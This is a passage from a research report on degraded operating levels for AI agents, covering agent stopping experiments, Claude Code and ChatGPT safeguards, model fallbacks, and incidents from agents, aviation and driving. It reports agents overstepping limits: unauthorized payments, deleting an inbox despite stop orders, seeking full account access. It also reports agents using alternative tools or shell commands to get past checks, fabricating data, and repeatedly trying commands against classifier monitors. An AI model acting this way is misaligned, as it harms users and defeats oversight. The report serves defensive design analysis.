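In most of these failures, the agent had enough information to recognize the problem. In the tasks where the problem appeared only partway through, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing and then made an unauthorized $500 transfer. Even Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best overall record of stopping, once used an alternative tool to get around a required check.

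Newer models alone may not solve the problem of agents failing to stop. Later Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than earlier ones, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks and worse at stopping.

### Three rules for a degraded level

Together, the experiments suggest that designers of a degraded level should keep the original route's safety requirements, tell the agent what is unavailable, and accept "not done" as an outcome, though the evidence for these rules is uneven.

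The first has the best support, from the ARGUS results. It also exposes a gap in levels that only remove permissions. If the invoice agent must match every invoice to a purchase order before paying and the matching tool breaks, a $500 spending cap would still let it pay an unmatched $300 invoice. The level has to block that payment until the agent or a person has matched the invoice another way.

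Telling the agent what is unavailable seems to make it more useful and more honest, but it doesn't make the agent safe. Besides the results on refusals and guidance, evidence comes from the ToolMaze benchmark. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) used it to test nine models on 400 tasks, with and without a warning that tools might fail and advice on how to recover. Every model did better overall with both. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate under faults rose from 22% to 42%, still far below its 77% without faults. Because the models received the warning and advice together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The warning also didn't name the tool that would fail.

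Even with the warning, recovery depended on whether the fault was visible:

| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns an error | 81% | 38% |
| The tool returns a plausible but wrong result | 28% | 18% |

(The figures are average recovery rates. Those in the bottom row follow from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.)

A permission that the company has withdrawn is most like a permanent error, and agents handled even permanent errors correctly less than half the time. Correct handling could mean finding another route or, if none existed, giving up. Advance notice is therefore worth providing, but the enforcement point can't depend on agents heeding it, because they ignored a correct warning in 68 runs.

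The most direct evidence for the third rule comes from Kaynar and colleagues, who added an instruction to their agents' prompts to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% and 44.9%). When the system refused access to a file, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data it didn't fall at all, because agents can't report missing data they haven't noticed.

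Agents that are allowed to stop also need a way to report that they have stopped, because many agents in Liu and colleagues' tests stopped without saying so. The company could require every run to end with a status for each part of the task, such as "invoice 1043: not paid, ledger unavailable", and have software compare that status with the payment tool's own log. None of the studies tested such a requirement. The company should also avoid judging agents only by how many tasks they finish, because that would count all 39 runs that finished after dropping a protection as successes and a correct stop as a failure.

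### Faults and deliberate restrictions

All this evidence is hard to interpret because a broken tool and a withdrawn permission call for different responses. If a scanner crashes, the user would often want the agent to find another way to finish, but if the company has withdrawn the agent's right to upload files, the agent should not look for another way to upload them. An agent that understands this difference might respect a deliberate restriction more than the experiments suggest. It might also treat the restriction as one more obstacle, much as DeepSeek-V4 did with the locked files.

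The experiments most similar to degraded operation gave mixed results. Agents that were denied access to a file mostly reported this honestly, but the refusal came with no explanation, and they may have taken it for a mistake. In the tasks with a missing tool, agents weren't told that it had been removed. In *Mind the GAP*, software deliberately blocked forbidden tool calls, and models attempted them about as often as when nothing blocked them. None of the studies included the strongest models of late 2026, and several relied partly on small or older ones.

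A better experiment would block the same tool in the same tasks and vary only what the agent is told about the block. Some agents would get an ordinary error, some a notice that the company had withdrawn the permission, and some the same notice with a reason and an expected end time. Half of the notices would arrive mid-task, since that is when a level usually drops. The researchers would count finished tasks, made-up answers, skipped safety steps and attempts to get around the restriction. A company could run a small version on its own agent, as long as it included some tasks that the degraded level makes impossible.

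## How deployed agent products restrict themselves and how users respond

Claude Code and ChatGPT already restrict their agents in ways that resemble degraded operating levels. Some restrictions start automatically when a check fails, while others are settings the user picks. How people use those settings is evidence of how much restriction they will tolerate.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

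Anthropic's documentation describes six permission modes for Claude Code:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and propose changes, but not edit the code |
| Manual | Mostly read |
| Accept edits | Also edit files in the project folder |
| Auto | Anything that a classifier model doesn't block |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or what the user approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
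| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

Claude Code's auto mode became the default for individual and Team plans in August 2026. In newer versions, it is the default on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Organizations that use the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

Users can switch between most of these modes with a keystroke, so the modes are mainly settings. There is also no simple ranking of how restrictive they are, because a user in Manual can approve a command that auto mode's classifier would block, while the classifier allows commands that the user never sees.

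When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the design sorts actions into three tiers. Read-only tools and actions that match a narrow user-written rule run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because version control makes them easy to review. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

Some users have written much broader rules, such as one that permits every Python command. Because a Python program can do almost anything, auto mode suspends these rules and sends the commands to the classifier. The rules return when the user leaves auto mode, so someone who switches to Manual to be more careful may allow Python commands to run with no check. This is the same mistake as letting the invoice agent search email freely after its last approver goes home.

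The classifier sees the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or what its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and instructions hidden on a web page don't reach the classifier. However, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or made it up.

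Anthropic describes a case from its own staff's use of Claude Code in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

### Checks on delegated work

Before an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the classifier checks the task description and can refuse it. This check is necessary because the main agent's instructions appear where a user's request would normally be, so once the sub-agent is running, anything the main agent asked for looks as if the user had authorized it.

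The classifier then checks the sub-agent's actions in the same way as the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work again, since the sub-agent may have read hidden instructions. This last check only adds a warning to the report, which the main agent still receives. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note to verify the work. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because agents in the ARGUS experiments sometimes ignored correct warnings.

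### What happens after repeated blocks

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told which rule it broke and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change these limits. This rule is the closest thing in Claude Code to a runtime certificate, because a failed condition moves the agent to a predefined level.

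Anthropic describes the rule as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. A limit is useful because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss a dangerous command. Suppose it misses 11% of them, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, and judges each attempt independently. An agent that tries three versions of a dangerous command then has a 30% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that tries 20 has a 90% chance. The true figures are probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version is likely to block similar ones.

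Manual approval, the lower level, is the weak point, because testers who approved commands by hand stopped far fewer dangerous ones than the classifier did. It is also very easy to return to auto mode, which resumes when the user approves the action, so one careless click both runs the action and restores the agent's autonomy.

An agent running unattended has no user to ask for approval. Anthropic originally had Claude Code end such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the change, but false alarms may be part of it. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured for an earlier version, an agent would collect 20 false blocks in about 5,000 harmless actions, which could end a long run unnecessarily. The change also lets an unattended agent keep trying after a refusal, although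 the classifier still checks every attempt.

Claude Code handles missing checks more strictly. It blocks an action if the classifier returns no verdict on it, and it starts a session in Manual mode if auto mode isn't available.

Commands that would delete an important folder, such as the user's home directory, trigger a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software refuses the command, and after three unanswered prompts it refuses further commands of this kind immediately. An absent approver therefore counts as a failed condition, as it does under the invoice agent's certificate. The prompt appears even in bypass mode, although a recent version lets users remove it there with the setting CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

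### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has a level that is close to "read without sending". OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that makes it harder for a prompt injection to send private data to an attacker. It turns off:

- live web access, leaving only stored copies of pages;
- images in responses;
- Deep Research, which writes reports from many web sources;
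- Agent Mode;
- network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor;
- live connections to outside services;
- file downloads.

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organizations such as large companies, schools and hospitals. At the time, it recommended the setting for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives, and said most users did not need it. In June, it began extending the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small business accounts.

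Workplace administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. OpenAI advises them that reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to one where an attacker might see the result, but warns that reading can still expose sensitive data to theft. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that on personal accounts, the setting blocks all write actions through connected services. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

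Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hidden instructions from influencing the model, so a malicious PDF could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. OpenAI also doesn't promise to block every data leak, and warned that risk may remain through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques (The Next Web, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that data could still escape through a convenience feature that the lockdown didn't cover.

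Lockdown Mode is a well-defined degraded level, but it has no automatic trigger. A user or an administrator has to turn it on, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page explains how a user can turn it off for a single chat. It doesn't protect someone who opens a suspicious file before anyone has turned it on. OpenAI could in principle have ChatGPT enter Lockdown Mode after it reads untrusted text, but the experiments with similar rules suggest that this would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

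### Switching to a less capable model

Providers also reduce service by switching to a less capable model. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs classifiers on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, lists the main triggers: offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that could be used for good or harm, attempts to copy the model, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models. A flagged request usually goes to an Opus model, which is less capable than Fable. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

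The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user didn't write can cause the switch to a lesser service. If the user switches back while the original request is still in the conversation, the classifiers may flag it again. Users can turn automatic switching off, but then a flagged request pauses the conversation.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the company's cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the classifier would block many harmless requests. The classifier works much like a certificate that grants full service only when there is positive evidence of safety. However, it mainly guards against users who want to misuse the model, whereas the invoice agent's levels protect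 the user from the agent.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar fallbacks for Opus 5 and 5.5. It also names two programs that let security professionals and life science organizations apply for models with fewer restrictions. Applicants must provide evidence about who they are and what they do, which a manipulated agent couldn't produce by itself. Zhang and Zhang recommend this kind of evidence for restoring authority.

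In 2025, OpenAI began moving some sensitive or emotional ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to a different model, which upset some users (Digitpatrox, *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*). *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex later sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice. After repeated flags, Codex could reroute every request from an account.

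With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the order of events so that the software first runs an extra safety check, which delays the answer. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. Many flagged requests in a short time can lead to extra checks on everything the account sends, including requests unrelated to security or biology. These checks end after a period without new risky activity.

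OpenAI applies a harsher rule to customers who build their own products on its most capable cybersecurity models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, these customers may temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious activity passes a threshold. A customer that doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier may lose access for its whole organization. OpenAI also recommends that customers block their own agents from taking sensitive security actions whenever nobody can review them.

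The products' restrictions therefore start in different ways:

| Restriction | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code asks the user again | Automatic: 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | The user approves an action |
| Claude Code refuses one action | Automatic: a block or a missing verdict | A safer route, or sometimes the user's approval |
| Claude switches to a weaker model | Automatic: a classifier flags the request | The user switches back, but may trigger it again |
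| OpenAI checks every request | Automatic: many recent flags | Time without new flags |
| OpenAI suspends access to a model | Automatic: activity passes a threshold | Time or an appeal |
| Plan, Manual or "don't ask" mode | Usually a choice | The user picks another mode |
| Lockdown Mode | A choice | The user or administrator turns it off |

Most of the automatic restrictions respond to a suspicious request or action. None checks whether a tool has changed version or a ledger matches the bank's records, both of which the invoice agent's certificate would check.

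### The hidden restriction in Fable 5

At launch, Fable 5 displayed a notice for most of its fallbacks, but not all. A 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would silently give reduced service for some requests about advanced AI development. The day after the release, Anthropic agreed to make this restriction visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

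Some critics objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that it was appalling to have access to the best models "rug pulled in an under the table fashion" (Fortune, 2026). Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work while everyone else keeps access. Willison welcomed the new notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

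Anthropic defended the hidden version by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Hiding the safeguard does help against attackers, but it also means honest users can't tell that an answer is worse than usual. In the experiments with faulty tools, agents made up more answers when data were silently missing than when they received a clear refusal. If a customer is running an agent on Fable 5, a silent downgrade could cause errors that nobody knows to look for.

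Visible notices don't prevent false alarms. Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*. The rate varied widely between users, however, and a biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly at launch, when Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests. The safeguard Anthropic added at the end of June also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

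Users of OpenAI's products have made similar complaints. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on the company's developer forum, a Codex user reports being unable to find out which prompt had caused a warning, which policy applied or what to avoid in future. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user worries about losing a paid account over ordinary programming. Both complaints are as much about missing explanations as about the restriction itself. Forum posts can't show how common false alarms are, since people rarely post about correct warnings.

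### What customers pay for reduced service

Contracts that set a lower price for degraded service are hard to find, as are independent surveys of how customers feel about it. The closest thing to such pricing is Anthropic's billing rules for flagged requests.

Customers pay nothing for a request that a cybersecurity classifier stops before the model has written anything, but they do pay if the classifier is for biology, copying or AI development. Anthropic says charging for these requests discourages coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false alarms are least common in these categories. When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far.

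Customers pay extra for the fallback model's answer, at that model's price. A biologist who pays by usage could therefore pay once for a harmless request that Fable 5 refused and again for a weaker answer from Opus. The fallback model also has to process the conversation from the beginning. Anthropic gives a credit for that, which covers some of the computing cost of the switch, but the rules don't compensate the customer for the weaker answer.

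Companies that use Anthropic's models through its API have to opt in to automatic fallbacks. Otherwise they receive a refusal and have to handle it themselves. If they opt in, Anthropic can retry the request on a weaker model and label the result so that the customer's software can detect the fallback. That label would be useful in a certificate, because other parts of an agent could then require an answer from the full model before taking a risky step.

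### How often people approve and bypass

The best usage figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement:

| Behavior in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |
| Active terminal users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |

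If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. The evidence of carelessness comes from the experiment with testers.

The 39% for plans shows that people push back on some questions. But a plan is much more likely to need changes than a command to list files, and rejecting a plan often means asking for a better one. So the difference between 3% and 39% can't measure how much more attention people pay to plans, or show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

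The rules that users write are probably the most worrying item in the table. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. It isn't entirely clear whether these are percentages of all active terminal users or only of those who have written a rule. The share of users with shell rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many people who appear to be in Manual mode have therefore already approved the commands that could do the most damage.

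People also hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default then, so some of the increase may come from people finding the setting. People who disliked the product may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

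Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions weren't mainly about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve every action also have less need to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it happens.

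Anthropic reports that auto mode users in Team and Enterprise accounts ship about 25% more pull requests. Since these users chose auto mode, they may already have been more productive or more enthusiastic about AI. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure code quality. Still, developers who believe the figure have a strong reason to avoid any operating level that brings back permission prompts.

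### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

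Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

These percentages describe only flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't report how often the safety system flagged each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind:

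| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions if the system flags 1,000 of each | 63 | 24 |
| Harmful sessions if it flags 1,000 manual and 3,000 auto | 63 | 72 |

If the system flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have had the higher rate of detected harm. The system could have flagged them more often because sessions in which the classifier blocked something would look suspicious but contain no harm. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, which gives them more chances to be flagged and to do damage.

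The users weren't randomly assigned to a mode either. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the people using it had chosen it. Some developers also go back to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse even if the two modes were equally safe. The comparison agrees with the experiment on testers, but it adds only a little evidence that auto mode is safer.

### Objections to restrictions and objections to interruptions

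One explanation for all this behavior is that users don't want safety restrictions. The 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode support this view, especially because auto mode already existed when Anthropic published the figure. Users in those sessions could have used auto mode to avoid most prompts and keep the classifier, though some may not have known about it or had access to it.

The other explanation is that users object to interruptions that seem pointless. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that use Claude Code. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving routine prompts, but the company thought it too dangerous to skip all checks. Before auto mode was available, the engineer Kai Zhou had started building a substitute that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive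 ones to a person.

Some of the same people choose more supervision when the stakes are higher. Zhou switches out of auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll software company Gusto, verifies every tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineering manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. One Gusto team found a block in about 10% of the recent sessions it analyzed, but still considered auto mode an improvement.

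Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they are probably happier with it than the average user. But some support comes from outside the company's marketing. The developer who wanted Anthropic to drop its restriction on AI development wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me" (Willison, 2026, in *OpenAI Help*). Lockdown Mode removes far more features, but users choose it and it protects their own data.

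The second explanation seems more convincing for permission prompts. People dismiss hundreds of nearly identical questions, yet some of them ask for more control when a mistake would be serious. This explanation doesn't fit the reaction to Fable 5 as well. A switch to a weaker model takes little of the user's time, but users resented it because they lost something they needed, sometimes without a reason they accepted.

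Degraded levels for agents could provoke both objections, since confirmation prompts take up users' attention and read-only mode limits what the agent can do for them. But a well-designed agent would drop to a lower level much less often than Claude Code in Manual mode asks for permission. People who click through their fiftieth prompt of the day might well accept a restriction that appears once a month, if the agent tells them which condition failed and how to restore full service. None of the usage figures measure whether they would.

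### What vendors gain

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people review commands badly, because it sells agents that can work for hours without human review. In its announcement, Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running. Vorwerck's article reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. This benefits Anthropic if customers use more of the service, but removing most of the prompts would also be expected to reduce interruptions.

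The announcement also includes results from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic paid to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on several models. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's automatic review mode. However, even in bypass mode, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Codex's automatic review made a larger difference, reducing the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

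The restriction on AI development also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The company says it wants to keep foreign adversaries from improving their AI, but also that its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. Both reasons may be sincere, but customers have more cause to doubt a safety restriction when it also hinders the vendor's rivals.

OpenAI has an incentive to keep Lockdown Mode optional. The setting disables Agent Mode and Deep Research, which are among the features people pay for, so a vendor that applied such restrictions automatically would risk losing users to a competitor that didn't. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many people use Lockdown Mode.

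But degraded service can also help a vendor sell a product sooner. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. It released the model in June with the broad block, and in August it introduced a new classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Professional biologists and drug developers still got the weaker model for much of their work.

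## Incidents during degraded operation in agents, aircraft and automated cars

In many reports of agents damaging files, the user had switched off the agent's restrictions. In others, the restriction was on but had a gap, or the user wrongly believed it was on. The best records of well-defined degraded levels going wrong come from aviation and automated driving, where investigators have recordings and official filings.

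### Restrictions in 290 reports of file damage

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run everything without asking.) Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub. The full set consists of 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

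Agents overwrote source files, erased whole drives and leaked passwords. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, at least some of the damage was permanent. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't give the user enough information to decide. These and some of the other causes show what had happened to the restriction in each case (a report can have several causes):

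| Cause | Reports | State of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 80 | Available, but switched off |
| Uninformative prompt | 31 | Enforced, but the user couldn't judge the request |
| Instruction not followed | 56 | Only requested |
| Shell command that got around a rule | 77 | Enforced, but with a gap |

The gap in the last row exists because the agent can reach the same file in two ways. If the software stops an agent from reading a file with its built-in tool, the agent can often print the file with a shell command, which the rule doesn't cover. A read-only level that removes just the editing tool would have the same gap.

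The agent ignored the user's instruction in 38 of the 56 reports in the third row. In 28 of those, a more obedient model wouldn't have helped, because the harness had replaced the older part of a long session in the agent's context with a summary that left out the instruction.

Some products have a fallback that can give an agent more authority after a failure, instead of less. They run commands in a sandbox, an isolated area with access to only some files, and if a command fails there, they offer to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. Strict rules can also lead users to turn off protections. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

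These counts don't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because we can't tell whether 80 reports is a lot without knowing how common the setting is. Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. These percentages aren't comparable, since the reports cover 13 products and a longer period, and people may use automatic approval for different work. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that automatic approval is hardly riskier than approving by hand.

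### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a less important test inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails from the real one.

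Yue ordered the agent to stop by instant message, but it kept going (Krebs on Security, 2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer where it was working.

The confirmation level existed only as a request in the conversation, so the agent could delete email whether or not anyone had confirmed. Yan cites the incident to make the point that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. Stopping, the one level that should always be available, also depended on the model reading and obeying a message. Software between the agent and the mailbox could have held every deletion until Yue approved it, and a stop button connected to that software could have worked from her phone.

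According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the agent failed while compacting its history of the large inbox, so the summary may have omitted her instruction. That would also explain why the failure didn't show up in the test inbox, if that inbox was too small to need compacting. In the terms of Shajari's method, the weeks of good behavior were valid evidence but didn't apply to an inbox of this size.

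### The failed upload

In Anthropic's failed-upload case, software enforced a lower operating level when auto mode stopped the agent from publishing the report on a public site and referred the decision to the user. The agent was looking for another way to finish its task, as many agents did in the experiments with broken tools, and no attack was involved.

Anthropic describes two other internal cases. In one, the agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and lined up deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the other, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the whole account. A company that lets an agent set up its own read-only level could end up giving it full control.

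Auto mode caught both. Anthropic selected these examples to show its product working, so they are good evidence that enforcement can stop a harmful detour, but they don't show how often it does.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders 23 months later and published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

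The A330 has degraded levels much like those in a ConSert. Computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a control law:

- **Normal law** keeps the aircraft within safe limits. It prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.
- **Alternate law** has fewer protections. Nothing prevents a stall, but a warning sounds.
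- **Direct law** has no protections, and the stick moves the control surfaces directly.

Three probes measure airspeed. If one reading differs from the other two, the computers ignore it. If the remaining two also differ from each other, or if the airspeed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers switch to alternate law.

That night, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most on any display. The autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law while the captain was resting and two copilots were in charge. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It stalled and hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

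The system detected the problem and switched levels as designed, but the claim that the remaining risk at the lower level was acceptable proved wrong. That claim depended on the crew keeping control, recognizing that the speed readings were unreliable and following the procedure for unreliable readings. Neither copilot had high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand. In BEA's simulation without pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

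The switch also made the pilots' job harder. The computers had detected inconsistent speeds, but the displays listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, without clearly naming the cause. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back by itself several times. For about ten seconds it was set to a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. BEA thinks the flight director's guidance may have led the crew to believe they were doing the right thing.

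The stall warning had a worse flaw. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the software treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid and turned the warning off. The aircraft stalled so deeply that its measured speed fell below this limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded by pulling up again, and the warning stopped. When a check returns "unknown", a certificate should not count the missing data as evidence of safety.

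BEA also studied 13 other flights on which A330s or the similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, but the investigators found no sign that any of the crews had applied the official procedure. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control because the procedure existed and known events of this kind had ended without a serious departure from the flight path. Their safety argument depended on a procedure that crews weren't applying.

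Thirteen good outcomes are also weak statistical evidence. Even if each event had carried a 20% chance of disaster, all 13 crews would have avoided disaster about 5% of the time. The true risk was probably much lower, since BEA knew of other events that it lacked the data to study.

In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). If the verdict stands, handing control to the pilots will not have freed either company from criminal responsibility. This may be relevant to vendors whose agents hand difficult decisions to users.

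### The Cruise pull-over

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still struck her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, explains that after a collision the car could either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this impact as a side collision and made the car pull over. Pulling over is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but here it added to the victim's injuries.

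The claim that switching to the fallback does no harm turned out to be false. Which of Cruise's two fallbacks is safer depends on the situation, as it does with confirmation and read-only for the invoice agent. A car that stops in a busy lane may cause another crash, and one that moves may drag somebody. The car chose the wrong response even though it had only two to choose from, compared with four for Rushby's jet engine.

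The choice depended on the car's assessment of the collision, which was inaccurate. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car hit her, and got its own position wrong (CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*). A fallback that moves the car needs its own safety condition, such as positive evidence that nobody is underneath. If the car can't establish that, it should stay still, at least until someone has checked.

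Some agent fallbacks also take actions. If the invoice agent loses contact with the bank halfway through a payment and requests a refund to be safe, it may cancel a payment that had gone through correctly. The agent needs evidence of what happened to the payment before it reverses anything.

Road testing alone would probably have missed the fault. After the accident, Cruise used past driving data and simulations built around the scenario to estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To have a 95% chance of encountering at least one such collision, the company would have had to drive about three times that distance, or 30 million to 300 million miles. Cruise then recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that the car would have stayed still.

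### Waymo during the San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that a vehicle waits until someone answers its request, and that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

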